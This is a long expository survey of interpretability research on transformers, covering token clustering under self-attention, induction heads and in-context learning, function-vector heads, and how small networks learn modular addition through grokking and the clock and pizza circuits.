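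The gap between the tokens closes more slowly when β is larger, because each token gives more weight to itself. If w is the weight that each token gives to the other, the gap φ changes as dφ/dt = −2w sin φ. When β is 5 and the tokens are 90 degrees apart, w is 0.7 per cent, so the gap initially closes about 75 times more slowly than when β is 0.

### Why the tokens end up together

The central theorem is that, in three or more dimensions, the simplified tokens eventually gather at a single point. This holds for any number of tokens, any β of 0 or more and almost every starting arrangement. Rigollet traces the theorem to earlier work on synchronisation on spheres and reports that mathematicians have recently proved the two-dimensional case.

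The proof uses an energy, as Hopfield's does for his memory network, although here the motion raises the energy:

E = (1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)

With β = 1, two tokens have an energy of 3.7 at right angles and 5.4 at the same point. Only the single cluster is stable. The tokens can also rest in other arrangements, such as at two opposite points, but a small push in the right direction starts the energy rising again. Like Hopfield's, this argument needs symmetry. It works if QᵀK is symmetric and equals V, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped.

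A second theorem holds for any fixed Q and K, as long as V is the identity. If all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they converge exponentially fast. Tokens placed at random almost certainly meet this condition if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real models often have that many dimensions when prompts are short, but their tokens do not start at random positions.

If every token became identical, the network would lose everything that distinguishes one word from another. Geshkovski and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, since real transformers keep such differences. They answer that complete collapse can take an extremely long time.

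### Clusters that last

*Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when β is large and the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts into a tight cluster. The tokens then stay near these clusters for a time that grows exponentially with β. If the clusters last 100 units of time at one value of β, they last roughly 10,000 at twice that value. They eventually merge, starting with the closest pair, and the energy rises in steps. A network with a limited number of layers could therefore stop long before all the clusters have merged.

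With infinitely many tokens, collapse is not guaranteed. In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that a smooth spread of tokens collapses exponentially fast if β is small enough and the tokens' initial average direction is not zero. They also constructed an arrangement with more than one cluster that does not change when β is 100 or more.

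The speed of collapse also depends on where a transformer rescales its tokens. Rigollet compares the options in a special case where every pair of tokens has the same similarity, ρ. If the network rescales tokens after attention, as in the sphere model, 1 − ρ eventually shrinks as e^(−2t). If it rescales them only as they enter attention, as GPT and Llama models do, 1 − ρ shrinks as 1/t². Between times 5 and 10, the remaining difference would shrink by a factor of about 22,000 in the first design but only 4 in the second. The result supports engineers' experience that the second design makes better use of many layers.

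The same special case leads to a prediction about long texts. As the number of tokens n grows, attention comes closer to averaging all of them together, unless β grows too. If β = γ log n and n is very large, a single attention layer makes all its outputs point the same way when γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and leaves their similarity unchanged when γ is above it. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 2, and at γ = 2 the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. According to Rigollet, several systems built for long texts, including Qwen, already increase β in proportion to log n.

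### Other weights, other behaviour

Training does not normally produce the symmetric weights that the energy argument needs. In *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, Mireles James (2026) studied three tokens in two dimensions with unrestricted matrices. If V both stretches and rotates the tokens, they can gather into a cluster that circles forever. Other matrices gave strong numerical evidence of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow until the paths are completely different.

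Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, used a simpler form of attention without the exponential. Depending on the weights, the tokens gathered and settled, gathered but kept moving, or never gathered. To measure the gathering, they doubled each token's angle and then calculated an order parameter like Vicsek's. Unlike Vicsek's, it equals 1 when the tokens form two opposite clusters.

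Opposite clusters also appear in networks with random weights. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave each layer a random V, as is usual at the start of training. They proved that two tokens end up either together or opposite each other, and that they can end up opposite only if cosh(2β) is greater than d − 2. In ten dimensions, β must be above about 1.4. The change occurred close to the predicted values in simulations of 40,000 pairs per setting.

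Fedorov and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 128 attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. It was more accurate when each layer's V started as a random matrix than when every V started as the identity, the setting that produces a single cluster in the simplified model.

Training can also affect when tokens cluster. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a model in which the attention weights are fixed and symmetric, but training adjusts the feed-forward blocks. Tokens that start with some bias towards a cluster gather in the early layers, stay together through the middle layers and can escape near the end. This happens because training rewards a useful final arrangement but penalises large weights. The total training loss is lowest when the feed-forward blocks do little to counter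 attention for most of the network and act just before the output.

Isobe and colleagues point out that removing large blocks of middle layers from trained language models does little damage, which resembles their plateau, but they do not claim to have explained it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average similarity between representations in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models drops in the last layer. This could be a sign of the predicted escape if the drop also occurs among tokens within a single prompt.

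### Token similarity in trained models

The original evidence for clustering in a trained network comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it a paragraph from a random Wikipedia article and calculated, at different layers, the inner product of every pair of tokens. More and more pairs had values near 1 as the text passed through the 24 layers. The clustering became stronger when they applied the same layer 48 times.

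ALBERT has feed-forward blocks and several heads, so clustering can occur in a complete transformer. But those parts may have contributed to the clustering, and the published histograms cover a single prompt. ALBERT is also unusually close to the simplified model because it repeats one set of weights across layers and does not use masking. Most current language models have separate weights for each layer and use masking.

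Measurements on Llama models are more mixed. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracked the similarity between tokens across the layers of five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. From layer to layer, later tokens became steadily more similar to the first token in the text, a "sink" that attracts a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Their similarity to an ordinary token, at position 50, showed no consistent trend. These findings are compatible because two tokens can each have a similarity of 0.5 to a third token and a similarity of 0 to each other.

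Masking might explain the first finding. If we add it to the simplified model, the first token attends only to itself and never moves, but it attracts all the others. The real sink token does keep a similar direction across layers. However, the simplified model also predicts that the other tokens will end up together, and the measurements at position 50 do not support this.

Tokens can also be very similar at one stage of training and different later. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) measured the average similarity of tokens in the last layer of Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. This similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another language model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

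OLMo-2's architecture did not change between those two steps, so the drop must come from its weights. This is the clearest evidence that architecture alone does not determine how far a transformer's tokens collapse. It fits the idea that training can overcome collapse, although the simplified model does not predict when or how.

### Growth and positional encoding

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, left out the rescaling step, so tokens can change length as well as direction. The researchers use "convergence" to mean that all the tokens shrink to zero. This happens, for example, when Q and K are the identity and V is its negative, so that attention subtracts the weighted average instead of adding it. If V is the identity, as in the sphere model, the tokens can grow without limit, which the researchers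 call "divergence".

Tokens that move apart can still cluster in direction. Two tokens at (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 unit apart, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. If they move to (100, 0) and (100, 10), they are 10 units apart, but the angle is only 6 degrees. Pham and colleagues found groups of tokens moving in similar directions in the later layers of complete transformers, including GPT-2 with its ordinary weights.

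They also trained language models whose attention weights had to satisfy either the condition for convergence or the one for divergence. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 33.05 for the convergence models, 32.37 for unrestricted models and 32.07 for the divergence models. The differences are small, and the restrictions also limit what the heads can learn, so token movement may not be the only cause.

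A transformer needs positional encoding to take word order into account. Absolute encoding gives each position its own list of numbers and adds it to the token there. In the equations of Pham and colleagues, this only shifts the tokens and hardly changes how they move. Rotary encoding instead rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are in the text.

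Pham and colleagues found that rotary encoding makes divergence more likely. In a trained model with the rescaling and feed-forward blocks removed, tokens grew and moved apart faster with rotary than with absolute encoding. Adding a learned term to further encourage divergence lowered perplexity from 32.35 to 32.04. But greater distances between tokens do not necessarily mean greater angles between them, so these results do not show that rotary encoding prevents clustering on the sphere.

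### A general tendency, but not an answer

The particle model has an advantage over many comparisons with swarms because it takes its interaction rule from the system it is meant to explain. It plausibly explains why attention tends to make tokens more alike, and it predicts how the strength of attention, the placement of rescaling and the length of the text affect this tendency. Researchers can test these predictions by changing one of these factors at a time.

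The theorems about complete collapse are much less informative about a particular trained model, because they assume special weights and often unlimited time. Similar equations with other weights can produce cycles or chaos. Token clustering is therefore weak evidence for the simplified rule, and its absence mainly shows that some of the omitted parts matter.

Geshkovski and colleagues interpret the final clusters as a small number of likely next words. That interpretation does not apply directly to models such as GPT, which compute the next word from the last token alone. The simplified rule also contains nothing learned from text. Given "The capital of France is", it moves the tokens according to their similarity but has no information that favours "Paris" over "Rome". A real transformer stores that information in the learned weights that the simplified model replaces with the identity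 matrix.

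## How induction heads were proposed and tested as a rule for in-context learning

A language model given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" may answer "Cairo", although nothing in the prompt names the task. This ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a one-line copying rule they had found inside trained transformers accounts for most in-context learning, but later experiments support a narrower claim.

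### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In-context learning improves abruptly early in training, and other abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones could not have predicted it. One of their examples was adding three-digit numbers. Krakauer and colleagues give scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for 13 billion and 80 per cent for 175 billion.

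In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many such jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and mistakes in them are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the individual digits right. That improvement is fairly steady, given that the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one.

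Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that their threshold for calling an ability emergent was too strict. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models of increasing size would not have met it.

Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' scores on two sets of exam questions during training. Scores began to rise only after the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted correct answers or used either of two continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition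 from different random starting points. Their scores on a continuous measure also fell into two clusters, which suggests that some training runs produced a solution and others did not.

The choice of metric therefore explains some jumps but not all. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether a particular jump reflects a new mechanism.

### A rule carried out by two heads

The copying rule applies when a token A has appeared earlier in the text, followed by B. If the current token is A again, the rule predicts B:

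A B … A → B

Two attention heads in different layers can carry it out together. Take the invented text "Mira Tolven waved. Mira", with one token for each word and one for the full stop:

| Position | Token | What the first head copies into its stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | Nothing |
| 2 | Tolven | "Mira came before" |
| 3 | waved | "Tolven came before" |
| 4 | . | "waved came before" |
| 5 | Mira | "A full stop came before" |

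The first head, called a previous-token head, copies the identity of each token into the stream at the next position. The second is the induction head. At position 5, its query matches any position whose stream contains "Mira came before". Only position 2 does, so it gets most of the attention. The induction head then copies the token at position 2, "Tolven", into the stream at position 5, which makes "Tolven" a more likely next word.

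The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. For each token in the copy, they measure how much each head attends to the token that came next in the original sequence. This prefix-matching score runs from 0 to 1.

More than one mechanism can implement the same rule. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where the first head finds the earlier "Mira" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

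### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another's output, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

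The models' mistakes also fitted the rule. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Even so, the two changes could have had a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers, which would make other mechanisms possible too. The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token:

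new keyⱼ = s keyⱼ + (1 − s) keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. When s is 0, the key for "Tolven" is the old key for "Mira", so one head can perform induction by itself. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers made induction heads easier to form and in-context learning changed too.

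Their strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning by this measure. Ablation also reduced it in small models with feed-forward blocks, but the heads and blocks interact, which makes the heads' contribution harder to determine.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They relied on timing and on examples of heads that seemed to follow a looser version of the rule, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. One head helped to translate between English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depended on the categories of the two words, and gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences. These examples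 make a broad role for induction heads plausible, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues called their case for the broad claim preliminary and indirect.

Later ablations confirmed that induction heads matter for predicting patterns within a prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance when researchers silenced all their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other heads had little effect.

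Copying also depends on components other than induction heads. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), silencing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Silencing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced copying by a similar or larger amount. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score dropped by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

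### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Copying cannot produce "Cairo" from a prompt that does not contain the word. In 2023 and 2024, two groups independently proposed another mechanism, in which some heads carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that it no longer demonstrates the task, and use a form of activation patching to replace the head's output with the saved average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

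In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They tested 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks.

At first, both kinds of head seemed to matter. But function-vector heads also tend to have high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing the top induction heads could remove some function-vector heads as well. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, removing heads of one kind while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still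 reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds had similar effects.

Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion largely because they measured in-context learning by comparing predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. A long text repeats many names and phrases, so copying helps to predict its later tokens. Naming a capital that is not in the prompt is a different skill, but researchers had used "in-context learning" for both.

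Sparing the overlapping heads is a sensible control, but it doesn't establish how much induction contributes in heads that do both jobs. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

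### Training with less copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need to learn the copying rule before they can develop other kinds of in-context learning. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier pair, which was 31.7 per cent of the text, so training rewarded that model much less for learning the rule.

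The model trained with less copying was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5 per cent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6 per cent. Some of those tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded examples containing the right answer, the model trained with less copying scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. The model trained with less copying also developed function-vector heads.

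In a separate control, Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens but chose them at random. At step 5,000, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the model trained with less copying. The drop in copying therefore came from which tokens they left out.

This is strong evidence that a sudden burst of induction heads is not a necessary stage. It does not show that models can do without induction heads, because some copying remained. The scores are also low, so larger models might behave differently.

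In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt assigns made-up endings to words, for example "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations, and the model must give the fourth, such as "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending from the closest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", gives "wug-or-um".

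Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the right one, and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion did not. The change also happened slowly during training. In OLMo-2 7B, the word "many" became more influential than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy did not exceed chance until about 1.5 trillion.

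Yang and colleagues tested whether the copying rule was merely getting in the way of a better one by training a small model with a penalty that almost eliminated the attention of ten copying heads to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the correct form. But when documents that define endings and then ask about them made up 3 per cent of a larger model's continued training, its rate of exact answers rose from near zero to almost perfect. Combining two definitions therefore seems to require the model to learn something in addition to copying.

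### Why induction heads form suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks. Each input gave the model two labelled images and a third to label, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random, so the model could not solve the task by memorising them. For a long time it chose one of the two labels in the input and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to almost 100 per cent.

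To explain the jump, the researchers fixed some steps of the computation at their correct values throughout training and watched the model learn the rest. They called this clamping and compared it to optogenetics. Clamping separated the circuit into three parts, which carry information forward from the previous token, match the query to it, and copy the label. Each part improved more or less smoothly when the other two were clamped, and the jump occurred when the model had to learn all three together.

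They illustrated this with a toy model whose success depends on a product. In its simplest form, a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at the rate:

da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

The equations for b and c have the same form. If all three start at 0.1, each initially grows at a rate of only 0.01, because improving one part achieves little while the other two are weak. If b and c were already 1, a would grow about 90 times as fast. The product abc takes about 8 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, but only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. Gradual learning on a continuous loss can therefore produce a jump that would remain under a different metric.

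Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain delays. More image classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. They also found that ablation after training can be misleading. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point because the other heads compensated, even though that head alone could reach 98 per cent.

An even smaller description may sometimes be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracked 19 quantities that together describe a small model during training. Three of them made up the induction head, and when the researchers let only those three change, the head formed in almost the same way.

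### What the training data must contain

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that predicts when induction heads appear in language models. They found that the number of training updates needed is approximately:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

B is the number of texts in each update, and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 780 updates. Doubling the number of texts in each update reduces the number of updates by 23 per cent. Predicted and observed timings, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

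Copying must also help predict the next token in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed them. Suppose one text offers a chance to copy at 10 per cent of positions, and copying is right 90 per cent of the time. In another text, these figures are swapped. Repeated pairs are equally common in both, but induction heads formed only with the first. This makes sense because a rule that is usually wrong does little to reduce the loss.

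No special set of examples seems to trigger the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the period when the heads normally appear.

Models also form fewer induction heads if they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

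### A mechanics of learning

The finished circuit shows how a model copies "Tolven", but it does not explain why training produced that circuit or predict when it would appear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of training is beginning to take shape. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics, because the loss determines the direction in which the weights move during training, much as forces determine how objects move.

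Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, since researchers already know the update rule and can record every weight. They see progress in several kinds of work, including simplified cases with exact solutions and short empirical laws for quantities such as the loss. They want the theory to follow from the update rule, make numerical predictions, and have clearly stated limits.

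Research on induction heads has produced early examples of both a simplified case, the three-part product, and an empirical law, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. But the exponents in that formula, 0.37 and 0.62, come from fitting a curve to training runs. A mechanics of learning would derive them from the update rule and the statistics of the text, and would also predict when they no longer hold.

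Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of circuits to biology. They expect their theory to describe mainly averages and other summary quantities, so it would not replace the study of circuits. It might predict when a model will start to copy without identifying which head will do the copying. Predicting when function-vector heads form would be a harder test, because they develop later and more gradually than induction heads and no similar formula for them exists yet.

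## Rules behind arithmetic in neural networks

Arithmetic is convenient for studying the rules networks learn because each sum has one right answer and researchers can check every problem of a given size. A right answer does not show which method the network used, though, because there are many ways to add. In small networks trained only on addition, researchers have found a method that can be written in a few lines of mathematics. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and three teams have given different descriptions of the method these models use.

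### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 plus 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network soon got all of its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this pattern, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns something that works on new ones, grokking.

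Grokking depends on how researchers train the network. It did not happen here without weight decay or a similar constraint. Weight decay keeps pushing the weights towards zero. When training included enough of the pairs, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on the training pairs and new pairs at the same time.

### Adding by turning

The trained network places each number on a circle. In the simplest case, the number n has an angle of 360n/113 degrees, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. Since a full turn corresponds to 113, adding the angles gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113.

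The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot simply add the angles. It has to combine the stored values, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

For 50 and 80, the first identity gives (−0.935 × −0.261) − (0.354 × −0.965) = 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

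score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as n runs from 0 to 113. The right answer has a cosine of 1 at every frequency. But with k = 1 alone, 18 would score 0.998, so a little noise could raise it above the right answer. Higher frequencies separate neighbouring answers better but give high scores to wrong answers farther away, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. With k = 2 alone, 73 and 74 would both score 0.998.

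The solution is to use several frequencies at once. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five. If all five count equally, the scores for three possible answers to 50 + 80 are:

| Frequency k | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
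| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does. Three of the frequencies hardly distinguish it from 17, but the other two rule it out.

### Testing the explanation

The first evidence came from the network's weights. When Nanda and colleagues broke down its learned representation of the numbers into waves, only six frequencies were strong, and the later parts of the network used five of them. In each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. The formula for the score, with one fitted strength per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs.

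Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The explanation therefore fit the outputs and also correctly identified which parts of them were unnecessary.

They also used the five frequencies to trace how the network changed during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only these frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when they are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the new method, but its ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400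 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

As with induction heads, gradual changes inside the network produced a sudden improvement in its answers. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the change because the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. However, both measures require knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use, so they can explain the jump only afterwards. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when a jump will happen.

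Other experiments support the result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated it for the same modulus. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. The delay before generalisation is easier to change than the method, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes shortening it by altering the network's architecture.

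### Clocks and pizzas

Small changes to the network can complicate the explanation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that some used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. They called the earlier method the clock and the new one the pizza.

A 12-hour clock face shows the difference between the clock and pizza methods. To add 10 and 3, the clock method adds their angles, 300 and 90 degrees, and gets 390, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The pizza method finds the point halfway between 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 30. For 5 and 8, which also add up to one o'clock, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, and doubling gives 390, which is again 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs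 with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, in two opposite slices of the pizza.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. In the formula, this weakness appears as an extra factor that shrinks the scores when a and b are nearly opposite:

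score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8 per cent of the time, and three circles together did so 91.4 per cent of the time.

That network's attention was fixed, so it could not depend on the numbers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. In an ordinary transformer, the output scores depended much less on the difference between a and b, as expected from a clock. When the researchers varied how much of the ordinary attention they kept, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp point, and some may have used both.

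*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each of the two formulas explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial outputs made with the other. Comparing both formulas on the same network, as Zhong and colleagues did, is therefore much more informative than showing that one fits fairly well.

Of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' study that answered every test problem correctly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clear circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these arrangements to later work. Even for this simple task, a network can answer every test problem correctly without using either of the two known methods.

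### Looking for one description

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about combining remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers fit the first condition and seven fit the second, but only 10 fits both.

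A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 cannot be split into smaller factors like this, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and only the right answer fits well with all the groups, as the table for 50 + 80 shows. They found that this account worked for networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. It also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matched their measurements.

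This description covers both the clock and pizza methods because it does not specify how a network forms each group, which is where the two differ. It describes what the networks have in common better than it describes how any one of them works.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between clock and pizza networks more directly. They analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together, using their values before negative sums are set to zero. These values formed a flat disc in a pizza network, as expected, but also in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in both. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs gave almost the same results.

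Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in the strict sense, where attention adds the angles by itself. Their evidence is strong for this early stage of the computation. But the final scores of the published clock and pizza networks still differed in how much they depended on the gap between a and b, so the networks are not identical even if they share a first step. The broad outline that Nanda and colleagues gave also still holds, since the networks turn numbers into angles and compare waves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correct the account of which part of the network does the multiplying, and how.

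### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect them to use a simple method. But Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circular representations of numbers in three of them. On sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent.

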